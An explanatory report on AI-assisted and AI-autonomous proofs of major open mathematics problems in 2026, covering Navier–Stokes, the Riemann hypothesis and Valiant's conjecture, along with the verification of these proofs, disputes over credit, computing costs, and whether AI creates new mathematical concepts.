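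After the check, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computing power. Companies seldom run such a test on a previously open problem. OpenAI picked this one because a model had already solved it, so the measured rate does not show how often the models would solve the other problems in the collection. The company did not say how many of those the model had failed to solve.

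### The Jacobian conjecture

Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the next problem in 1939, according to CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu*. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. For example, one polynomial map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), and another undoes it by sending (x, y) to (x − y², y). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches area or volume near each point, and for this example it equals 1 everywhere. Keller asked whether every polynomial map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere can be undone by another polynomial map.

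On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture is false. He had a counterexample in three variables. Monash Lens used the words of his post as the title of its article, *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Claude Fable 5 had been working on the problem during that day's World Cup final.

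A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is easy to check. It must send two different inputs to the same output, because any polynomial map that has a constant nonzero Jacobian determinant and sends different inputs to different outputs has a polynomial inverse. Anyone can therefore multiply out the determinant to see that it is a nonzero constant, then substitute the two inputs. Within a day, others had posted Lean versions, and then Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result in Isabelle, a proof checker that shares no code with Lean.

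Who contributed what is less clear than the mathematics. Ramos and colleagues report that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. A person chose the problem and the model seems to have found the answer, which puts the result near the autonomous end of the scale. But the credits are too brief to show how much Alpöge steered the search. OpenAI, by contrast, had published an abridged version of its model's reasoning on unit distances.

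### Fermat's Last Theorem

The Jacobian counterexample fits on a page, but in August Anthropic tested how much formal mathematics its models could write for a long proof. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia University builds formalization tools, wanted to see whether Claude could make any progress on Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic, Claude worked largely autonomously and produced the first complete computer-checked proof in 11 days.

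Claude worked through a shared graph of theorems in a system called Prove2Me. Each node holds one statement, and the system adds a proof once the checker accepts it. An agent can therefore build on a statement while others are still trying to prove it. The finished graph contains 29,511 theorems, or nearly 2,700 for each day of work, according to Anthropic's technical report (2026). About 2.5 million of the 13 million lines are repetitive code that a program generated. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, and two outside tools accepted it, comparator and nanoda, the latter a checker written independently of Lean's own.

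Claude worked largely independently, but Peng chose the goal and the argument was already known, so Claude did not have to discover anything. In its work on Riemann that autumn, Claude had less independence but more to discover.

### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids and treat a fluid as continuous, ignoring its molecules. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a generalized sense. Nobody knew whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed somewhere within a finite time. Mathematicians call this a blowup. Real fluids can't reach infinite speed, so the equations stop describing them at a blowup. Viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, works against blowup by smoothing out the motion.

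Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes prize problem. Proving any one of its four statements, A to D, settles the problem. According to A and B, a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, either in unlimited space or in a pattern that repeats. According to C and D, a fluid can break down in those two settings, where a smooth outside force may act on it. OpenAI released a proof of C and D on September 8 and describes it in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

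The fluid in the proof begins at rest. A smooth force sets it moving, and it forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a long, thin strand. The core shrinks as it speeds up, which keeps the total energy finite. The hard part is making the acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms in the equations, which all grow without limit, cancel so exactly that the remaining force stays smooth.

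Only C and D allow a force, so A could still be true. Scientific American explains that the forced version satisfies the wording of the prize but doesn't answer the question many experts had in mind, which is whether a fluid can blow up by itself.

Both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on a general strategy worked out by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Fefferman called the two men the heroes of the story. Most specialists were using computers to simulate a possible blowup and then bounding the errors. In his 2021 dissertation, Martínez-Zoroa developed a method that needed no computer. It combines an infinite cascade of layers, each a well-behaved solution, into a single solution that blows up. By 2023 the pair had made this work for the Euler equations, which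 describe a fluid without viscosity, but the outside force was too rough to satisfy the prize rules. The remaining task was to make the force smooth.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, took up their approach about a year before the announcement. He worked with Alpöge and used language models from several companies. Progress was slow until August 15, when they proved blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force, according to Scientific American. By August 22 they had a proof that Lean accepted. They planned to spend more time on a readable paper.

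OpenAI says its staff heard a rumor on September 1 that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. The company had begun training a new model four days earlier, and it launched groups of agents on every Millennium problem still open. For Navier–Stokes, staff assigned some groups to prove that fluids stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. They also gave the agents easier problems, including Euler blowup without any force, which OpenAI says nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours.

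That success led staff to move agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and show them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. They switched to a further-trained version of the model when it became available. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents, which exchanged 2.7 million messages and reached a solution on September 5. GPT-6 Astra then wrote the Lean version.

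By this account, the proof came from the agents, and staff chose which problems the agents worked on and what material they saw. Those choices took some mathematical judgment, since deciding that an Euler solution makes Navier–Stokes promising is the kind of decision a research supervisor makes. The result is still closer to autonomous work than to a guided partnership, because no staff member is reported to have suggested a step of the argument.

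Buckmaster published the Euler results just before midnight on September 7, about 12 hours ahead of OpenAI. He alleged that OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method, which OpenAI denied, according to Scientific American. Quanta Magazine reports that he also seemed to suggest in his statement that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have benefited from work he and Alpöge had done with the company's models. He also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

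OpenAI accepts that the rumor it acted on was about Buckmaster and Alpöge, and it recognizes their priority on the forced Euler problem. It maintains that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before publication and that nobody accessed specific user data. It says it cannot rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but it thinks this is unlikely.

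Public evidence doesn't settle whether any private work reached the model. The agents could have succeeded without a leak, because some groups were told to look for a breakdown with a force and all could read a stored copy of the internet, which presumably included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. But even a false rumor is useful to someone deciding where to spend millions of dollars, and people outside OpenAI at least prompted it to make its attempt when it did. The quarrel also affected how mathematicians use these tools, because researchers have to decide whether they can trust AI companies with unpublished discoveries, as Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) points out.

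On November 20 Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a blowup with no outside force. This answers the question OpenAI's proof had left open, so Understanding AI calls it the stronger result. It would also settle the prize problem by itself, since the rules permit a force of zero. According to Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI*, Buckmaster and Alpöge released the paper before they finished editing it because they feared others would publish first. They had spent more than a year guiding language models in work on a strategy that came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

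### OpenAI's October release

After Navier–Stokes, OpenAI took the opposite approach, using little computing per problem and almost no supervision. It gave an internal model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts on October 6. Nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* in The Indian Express. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service.

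OpenAI did not publish the prompts, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, but *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a line from one. The line told the model that it was meant to resolve the problem even if the problem was "open". It contains no mathematics, so OpenAI's results are the most clearly autonomous of the year. People chose the problems, decided which answers were significant enough to publish, and organized them.

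The release contains 372 families of related papers. Counts of its results vary because a family can include consequences and alternative proofs as well as a main result. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how well computers can approximate solutions to hard problems, and an answer to the free group factor problem, open since the 1940s. By one ranking that thezvi cites, the release settled 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics.

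Much of the checking still depends on human readers. Lean versions exist for 42% of the main results, but Kevin Buzzard found about 38 cases in which the code does not state the main theorem. Without those, the share confirmed by a proof checker is closer to 36%. OpenAI consulted a panel of mathematicians, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, on how to publish the results, but the panel did not endorse the findings, according to IBTimes Australia.

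The result that surprised number theorists most was about the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function all have real part 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, a result that mathematicians call the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians already knew that the real parts lie between 0 and 1, and they could exclude zeros very close to the edge at 1. But the region they could exclude grew thinner at larger imaginary parts, so they couldn't rule out zeros with real parts closer and closer to 1.

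The 7/8 bound limits how irregular the prime numbers can be, because the zeros control the error in the standard estimate of how many primes there are below a given number. For primes below 10⁸⁰, ignoring smaller factors, the error could be as large as about 10⁷⁰ if the zeros' real parts can reach 7/8, but only about 10⁴⁰ if they all equal 1/2. Alex Kontorovich wrote that a person would have earned "an instant Fields Medal" for the new bound, as Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*.

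The quasi-Riemann proof is also one of the few results in the release that did not come from the standard procedure. People edited its text for readability, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, which also lists a special case of the Hodge conjecture among the exceptions. It is unclear how much extra help or computing the exceptions received, so the "single prompt" description may not apply to the most famous result.

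### The Riemann hypothesis

Anthropic had already attempted the full Riemann hypothesis in August. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reports that Claude used 60 subagents and went through about 650 ideas that did not work, while people offered little more than encouragement. The attempt raised the share of zeros that mathematicians could place on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%, a large advance that still left about a third unaccounted for.

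Alpöge's six-week attempt began on October 6, the day of OpenAI's release. He started from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov, according to Hindustan Times. Stepanov had proved a similar statement in a setting where polynomials take the place of whole numbers and the task becomes counting the points on a curve. Stepanov constructed a function with a repeated zero at each of these points. A function of limited degree can have only so many zeros, which limits the number of points. One confirms a repeated zero by taking the function's derivatives, but whole numbers have no derivatives.

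Alpöge writes that he found a substitute for the derivatives in a chain of theta lifts, transformations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. His explanation matches the idea that Michael Rubinstein later picked out in the proof, since divisibility by a very large number plays the same role for whole numbers as a repeated zero does for polynomials. The argument works only if the chain has the right length, which Claude worked out. It suggested the square root of X, where X is a quantity in the argument, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026).

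HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that the breakthrough came on November 15 and that the timeline in Alpöge's note reaches the generalized Riemann hypothesis the next day. The proof covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. It does not cover every function to which mathematicians have extended the hypothesis.

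Alpöge wrote that he knew little about higher-rank automorphic forms, the symmetric functions on which much of the proof depends, and that his own summary of Claude's steps "might make zero sense". Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the collaboration to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", as quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Claude counts as a guided partner here because Alpöge chose the starting point and supplied the key substitution.

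Alpöge's proof was checked more thoroughly than any other result that year. Its files contained 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 modules. Andrew Sutherland compiled them all, and dozens of other people did the same without finding an error, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Sutherland confirmed that the five main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. The checker nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, accepted it in a little over three. A third checker hit its limit on computing steps on five modules but accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit, according to HeadTopics. He also checked whether the proof yields other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, a test that could expose a faulty definition.

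In their joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib groups said that con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument. According to Mint, the groups also ran the checks on an inert copy of the proof so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Two separate comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib.

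So many checks were needed because Alpöge released no ordinary written proof. He said Claude's draft ran to more than 250,000 pages and that he would not post it because it was unreadable. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he later apologized for a joke about that figure, so the number may not be reliable. Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand.

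We can't attribute the difference between August and November to a mathematician's guidance, because too much else had changed. Anthropic may have been using a better version of Claude, and the quasi-Riemann proof had appeared in between. It is also unclear how much that proof helped. Alpöge's timeline begins with it, but Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* quotes Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, who thought at first glance that the new proof used "completely different ingredients". The quasi-Riemann proof may have helped mostly by suggesting that the problem had become approachable.

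A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 900-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the generalized hypothesis for almost 12 years without any AI. Masullo described the draft as unfit for submission, with many imperfections still to fix. Conrad, who supervised his doctorate, found it credible and without major gaps, according to Off the Kuff. The draft takes a completely different approach from Alpöge's. Masullo has no Lean version, so specialists have to check the draft by reading it, and they had not finished by late November. Conrad said that Masullo avoided AI partly because he didn't trust it with his ideas, since a model might use them in a proof without crediting him.

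If Masullo's draft holds up, a person working alone was close to a proof, and AI brought it forward by perhaps a year or two rather than by decades. Forecasters who expected a proof in 2059 would then have underestimated mathematicians as well as machines. If the draft fails, Alpöge and Claude's proof is stronger evidence that the problem was beyond people working unaided. Masullo spent 12 years on the problem, which is the only public measure of how long it might take a person, while Alpöge and Claude spent about six weeks.

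### Valiant's conjecture

Three days after the Riemann announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs of a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant posed in 1979. It concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, the two formulas also add up the same products and differ only in their signs. A table with 13 rows and columns has more than six billion of these products.

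The signs greatly affect how hard the calculation is. Gaussian elimination, a method that students learn, finds the 13-row determinant in about 1,400 arithmetic steps. Nobody knew a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and Valiant conjectured that none exists. The class VP contains polynomials that a computer can evaluate with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only moderately with their size. VNP is a broader class that includes the permanent. Valiant's conjecture is written VP ≠ VNP, and mathematicians regard it as an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P ≠ NP, although a proof of one does not give a proof of the other.

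Anthropic's 70-page paper lists Claude as its only author and credits the discovery to an internal research model, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. It proves that no shortcut exists for computing the permanent or a polynomial that counts round trips through a network. The second polynomial is needed because in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. According to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*, the round-trip result holds in every such system, and the Lean version is about 73,000 lines long.

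OpenAI published its own proof, with its own Lean version, about six hours later. The two proofs take different approaches, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents had needed 17 hours for the Lean work alone, so the company very probably did not start only after seeing Anthropic's paper. It may well have hurried to release a proof it already had. A second proof by a different method strengthens the evidence that the leading models can now solve such problems. But the companies choose similar targets, so adding up their successes would overstate the number of problems solved.

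Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that three separately written checkers accepted Anthropic's proof. Anthropic said in its notes that no human mathematician had checked the proof when it was released. This is the most complete case of machine work among the five, since AI wrote the argument, the paper and the formal proof, and programs did the checking. People at both companies still chose the problem, and the published accounts contain too little about the prompts to rule out mathematical guidance.

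A day later OpenAI released nine more papers. One proves that the best possible exponent for multiplying large square tables of numbers is exactly 2.25. The exponent describes how fast the work grows as the tables get larger. The question had been open since 1969.

### Failures and costs

The public figures for computing power are patchy, but they show how much the methods differ:

| Work | Agents | Time or computing |
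|---|---|---|
| Euler equations without a force | nearly 100 | about 50 hours |
| Navier–Stokes with a force | about 10,000 | 88 hours, plus 17 for Lean |
| October release | mostly one per problem | about 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro per result |

If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or about a century of continuous work. The actual total was probably lower, because OpenAI added agents gradually. Its executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, although the internal model may cost more or less to run.

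The October figure of three hours is an average over results, so it leaves out failed attempts. If each of the 4,000 problems took three hours, the whole sweep used about 12,000 hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 families of results. The true figure may be higher, since runs that don't find a proof probably last longer. Thirty-two hours is little computing time for a problem that specialists have failed to solve for decades, but it is more than ten times the reported average.

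Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published the computing costs of the Riemann proof or the two proofs of Valiant's conjecture. The Riemann proof also took six weeks of work by Alpöge, a gifted mathematician, which a token count would not include. A company with the same model but without Alpöge might not get the same result.

Published failures are rarer still. One exception is Anthropic's report of 650 unsuccessful ideas on the Riemann hypothesis, which appeared alongside an unexpected success. OpenAI disclosed that it had launched agents on every open Millennium problem in September and solved only Navier–Stokes. But it moved agents away from the other problems as soon as the Euler result arrived, so they may have failed for lack of time. Outsiders cannot tell whether the agents made a serious attempt at P versus NP and the Hodge conjecture or worked on them for only two or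 three days.

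## Finding proofs compared with inventing concepts and questions

Every famous problem that AI helped settle in 2026 was a question that a person had already posed. Many cautious mathematicians now base their argument on this point. They accept that machines find proofs, but say that proving stated conjectures is only part of mathematics. Researchers also choose the questions, form the concepts needed to ask them, and explain the answers so that other people understand them. A machine could be superhuman at finding proofs and still be poor at these other tasks.

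### Theorems as a currency

In his spring 2026 essay *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis, a former research mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, illustrates the difference with his own work. He ranks one result from an old preprint as the second best of his life, yet its proof takes only a few pages, and he knew it was true as soon as he thought of it. The hard part was sensing that something like it should hold and finding definitions in which he could state it. He never submitted the preprint to a journal, but he then made his reputation by using one of its definitions to settle a classical conjecture. Bessis calls the David who solved the conjecture a "social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions.

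He also quotes Peter Scholze, a 2018 Fields medalist, who needed months to find a good name for one of his concepts and another two or three years to write down the correct definition. Scholze found this far harder than the proofs. But he adds that nobody finds the right definitions by pure thought, because a researcher first has to find a problem that requires a new concept.

Universities reward theorems because anyone competent can check a proof, while the value of a definition is a matter of opinion. This worked well for a long time because people could rarely solve a big conjecture without a new idea, so a solution was good evidence of one. Bessis argues that this no longer holds with AI, because a system can prove a conjecture without forming a concept. Such a proof still earns the reward but may leave nothing for others to build on.

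The history of famous problems supports him. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) recounts that few people needed to know whether Fermat's Last Theorem was true, but Andrew Wiles had to develop many new tools to prove it. William Thurston, the geometer whose ideas led to the solution of the Poincaré conjecture, said that such results matter mainly for the understanding people gain while pursuing them.

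In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, whose ideas people can grasp and reuse. The two used to come together because nobody could write a very complicated argument without grasping the ideas behind it. Mathematicians chose the Millennium problems in the hope of fruitful solutions, and the Clay Mathematics Institute says that a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem would give "not only certitude, but also understanding". De Toffoli and Duede therefore call OpenAI's result an answer and not yet a solution.

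An intelligible argument without a complete proof also causes trouble. Thurston announced a major theorem about three-dimensional spaces with a proof that left too much out, and in 1993 the mathematicians Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained that such gaps can block a field instead of inspiring it. Formal proofs would have helped in such cases.

Bessis admits that this argument sounds like a convenient excuse now that machines are learning to prove theorems, but Thurston made it in 1994. Mathematicians also encouraged outsiders to measure mathematics by its theorems. G. H. Hardy called exposition work for "second-rate minds", and Bessis describes an unwritten code under which definitions earned no credit. Bessis sees nothing magical in the human brain and expects artificial systems to surpass it eventually, including at inventing concepts, though he gives no date. But he claims they may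 succeed at proofs long before they succeed at concepts.

### Where the Poincaré conjecture came from

Michael Harris wrote on Silicon Reckoner in 2021 that his colleague Jean-Michel Kantor doubted AI would ever come up with the Poincaré conjecture by itself, meaning the question as well as the proof.

Mathematicians already knew that they could classify closed two-sided surfaces by counting holes, since two with the same number of holes are the same apart from stretching and bending. Henri Poincaré asked whether similar counts, called Betti numbers, would classify spaces of higher dimension. In 1892 he showed that they do not, by constructing different three-dimensional spaces with the same Betti numbers. To tell them apart he used a new concept, the fundamental group, which records the loops one can draw in a space and which of them can be deformed into one another. In 1900 he claimed that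 a refined version of the counts was at least enough to recognize a sphere. In 1904 he refuted this claim and asked whether the fundamental group would be enough, a question that became the Poincaré conjecture.

John Stillwell, who translated Poincaré's papers, left the serious errors in place because they had stimulated Poincaré's later ideas. Harris imagines an artificial topologist that learns from the same errors by following Poincaré around. He notes that the simplest version would explore only where Poincaré was already going.

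A modern system could plausibly have done some of this work. AI is good at refuting natural guesses, as Claude showed with the Jacobian conjecture. Poincaré's harder step was deciding what to ask once the guess had failed, and none of the best-known results of 2026 is an example of that. The closest is Anthropic's August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, in which Claude failed at the assigned problem and instead improved a bound, but people had already been improving that bound for decades. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, says in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) that choosing problems is a judgment call that people will be making for a while.

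### Conjectures made with machines

Machines have helped people find conjectures for years. Kontorovich's 2023 *Notes on a path to AI assistance in mathematical reasoning* cites a 2021 *Nature* paper by Alex Davies of DeepMind and colleagues, the source of the knot theory result mentioned earlier. Their network used measurements of the curved space around a knot to predict its signature, a whole number defined algebraically. Mathematicians on the team combined the most influential measurements into a new quantity, the natural slope, and conjectured that the signature is about half the slope, with an error limited by the volume of the space. After counterexamples were found, the team proved a corrected version with an extra factor.

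Kontorovich describes this work as statistics on large tables that ordinary programs had produced. He describes the 2022 discovery of murmurations, which are wavelike patterns in data on elliptic curves, the same way. He compares this approach to that of Carl Friedrich Gauss, who guessed how the primes are distributed by studying tables of them.

Language models can write conjectures directly, and developers use these as practice material. In 2025 Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma of Stanford described a system that alternates between proposing statements and proving them. It learns to propose statements it can barely prove, which keeps the training at a useful level and partly answers Szegedy's worry about where problems would come from. But a question about some remote digit of π can be as hard as anyone likes without being interesting.

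Programs can partly judge a conjecture by testing it on examples, searching for earlier versions and estimating how hard it is to prove. But whether it is worth proving depends on what people do with it afterward. Physics World describes a similar test for new frameworks, which is whether they keep turning up in different branches of mathematics and whether other researchers adopt them. This evidence takes years to appear, so an excellent question that an AI system poses in 2029 might look ordinary in 2030.

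Bessis wants mathematicians to accept subjective judgment and rate AI on a scale like the one for self-driving cars. An AI system that solved every problem on a benchmark might then earn a three out of ten. He points out that people already use such judgment when they decide which problems belong on a list like Erdős's or Clay's. But mathematicians who drew up their own scale could be suspected of reserving the top levels for their own work, and Bessis does not say how the raters would guard against that suspicion.

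### Whether the machines' tools are new

Optimists reply that new ideas are already visible inside the proofs. In May 2026 there was little evidence of this. François Charton, an engineer at the startup AxiomMath, told Physics World that theory building was "completely out of reach right now". Thomas Bloom said that as far as he knew AI had done nothing interesting in category theory, one of the most abstract fields. There are now several cases to examine, the earliest of which had just appeared at the time.

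Erdős problem 1196 is about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as 6, 10 and 15. The problem, from 1966, asks whether the sum of 1/(a log a) over all members a can be more than slightly above 1 when every member is very large. Specialists had begun by rephrasing the question in terms of probability. GPT-5.4 Pro skipped that step and proved in less than a page that the answer is no. Terence Tao told Castelvecchi that the proof nevertheless implied a link between whole numbers and probability.

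Jared Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician who works on primitive sets, compared the proof to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention". Daniel Litt called the result only "reasonably interesting". Both can be right, because the model took an original route that experts had avoided but did not need a new concept. People understood the proof at once because it was short.

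The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson posed with Andris Ambainis in 2009, was a harder case. Aaronson explains it in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). The conjecture concerns polynomials of degree d in any number of yes-or-no variables, whose value always lies between 0 and 1 and varies by a reasonable amount. It says that at least one variable must have a noticeable influence on the value, and that the size of this influence depends on d and not on the number of variables.

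The conjecture matters for quantum computing because, when a quantum algorithm looks up a few bits of its input, its probability of answering yes is a low-degree polynomial in the input bits. If some bit always has a real influence, an ordinary computer can read that bit, then the next influential one, and so on until it can predict the quantum algorithm's answer on most inputs. The proof therefore rules out enormous quantum speedups for yes-or-no questions about random data, at least when speed is measured by the number of bits looked up. An earlier attempted proof, which Aaronson publicized in 2019, turned out to be wrong.

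An AI system found the proof that held up. Four Stanford researchers then wrote an explanation of it and called its combination of ideas novel. They were well placed to judge this because they had worked through the proof closely enough to explain it, but calling the combination novel is a weaker claim than calling the ideas themselves new.

OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture contains something that looks more like an invention. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for many years, read it on the evening of the release, and her husband Aaronson published her messages in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Proofs in this area often depend on a code, which stores information with enough redundancy that a few random checks can detect errors. Moshkovitz reported that the model had used a recursive construction to build "a completely new bizarre code", not either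 of the two she would have expected. She suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist. The new code would be a real contribution if other researchers found uses for it, but it could also turn out to be a clumsy substitute for something simpler.

The strongest claim that AI is building theory concerns the complexity results of late November. Root.cz reports that many of them share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are tables of numbers with three or more dimensions, and concludes that AI is apparently creating general tools as well as solving single problems. The Bulgarian news site Dir.bg describes one example, a separate OpenAI paper on geometry in the "asymptotic spectrum" of tensors. The matrix multiplication proof builds on that paper.

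That proof also connects two distant subjects. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică*, it uses the task of checking a list of words for repeats. A matrix multiplication method with an exponent below 2.25 would make certain calculations for that task easier than another theorem allows, so no such method exists. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected any lower bound above 2 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

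A paper that states general results for others to use looks much more like theory than a single long proof does. Still, the asymptotic spectrum was Volker Strassen's idea from the 1980s, not a machine's. The same company's model wrote the tool and its first application, so the framework has not yet proved useful to anyone else. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the two proofs of Valiant's conjecture each show that the cost of the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. But the lower bound they prove grows far more slowly than the cost of the best known method, which roughly doubles with every added row. If the new tools are good, researchers should be able to use them to narrow that gap.

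### Old ideas in new combinations

Jonathan Keating has given the most useful comments about the two results on the Riemann hypothesis. He told Hindustan Times that OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof uses many things that people had toyed with but lacked "the courage or the foresight or the mental capacity to put together". His first impression was that Alpöge and Claude's proof had different ingredients, but he gave it within days of the proof's release, before anyone had read much of it.

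Alpöge writes that he and Claude combined two quite different ideas, one of which was "new and shocking". His account of the later stages is less reliable, because he admits that he had not mastered the mathematics around the argument when he announced it. Most of the tools that mathematicians have so far identified in the proof were already established. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the Lean files, lists theta lifts, Galois representations and a family of bounds from Iwasawa theory, all of which number theorists had developed for other purposes.

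Bessis calls the unused value in existing mathematics the Overhang, and thinks it is gigantic. Professional mathematicians have typically read a few hundred papers out of millions, so they miss most of the connections that a model can find by reading more widely. Just after inventing the definition he was proudest of, Bessis discovered that it was essentially the same as an obscure construction in a distant field. He thinks a good language model might have noticed the resemblance sooner and reached the result before he did.

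The Overhang would explain how AI can settle famous conjectures without much new theory, but it doesn't make the results unimportant. Mathematicians celebrate connections between distant fields, and Tao had said that the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection. The proof may well count as a new connection. Bessis's own story also shows that judgments of novelty are unreliable, since even the inventor of a definition could not tell whether it was new.

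If the proof mainly uses known tools, the old argument about famous problems is weaker, because mathematicians may have underestimated what existing theories could prove.

Whether others can build on a result is a better test than whether it feels new, and AI results show early signs of passing it. Alpöge recognized one of the arguments in OpenAI's October release as a version of Stepanov's method without its repeated zeros, and his timeline for the Riemann proof begins with a step of that kind. Nine days after he announced the proof, Axiom Math extended the method to the zeta functions of two large families of number systems, according to Root.cz. The extension assumes three theorems that Axiom did not formalize. So people and AI systems are reusing AI-made arguments within weeks, though so far mostly in or close to the AI industry.

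### What people have understood of the Riemann proof

Kontorovich described this situation three years before it happened. In his 2023 notes, he imagined that AI might produce a "million-line, dense, incomprehensible proof" of the Riemann hypothesis, and that people like him would spend the rest of their lives trying to understand it. He called this the nightmare scenario and thought it was distant science fiction. In a footnote, he wondered whether another AI would simply explain the proof. Bessis imagined a two-million-line proof appearing in about a year, though he did not expect exactly that to happen.

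The real proof had 17 million lines and came about eight months after Bessis's essay. Claude's written version, which Alpöge never released, ran to about 60,000 pages, not the 250,000 Alpöge had joked about, according to Landymore. Anthropic's staff and Claude later published a version of about 300,000 lines that is easier to read, alongside the 76,000-line one.

Several people have since used AI to reconstruct the argument in ordinary mathematical language:

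| Account | Length | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rubinstein's guide, second version | 265 pages | Thirteen steps that it states but does not prove |
| Naskręcki's reconstruction | 1,155 pages | A full review by people |
| The rh-lean-roadmap project | 1,687 pages | A full review by people |
| Holtz's short derivation | a research paper | One central estimate |

The outline of the proof is now fairly clear. It compares weighted sums over the primes with their expected values, and shows that certain combinations of these sums exceed the expected value by no more than about √x throughout ranges of arbitrarily large x. A zero of the zeta function with real part 0.6, for example, would make the sums swing above and below the expected value by about x^0.6, so the bound would fail somewhere in those ranges. Hence there are no zeros to the right of the critical line, and because the zeros are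 symmetric about that line, there are none to the left either.

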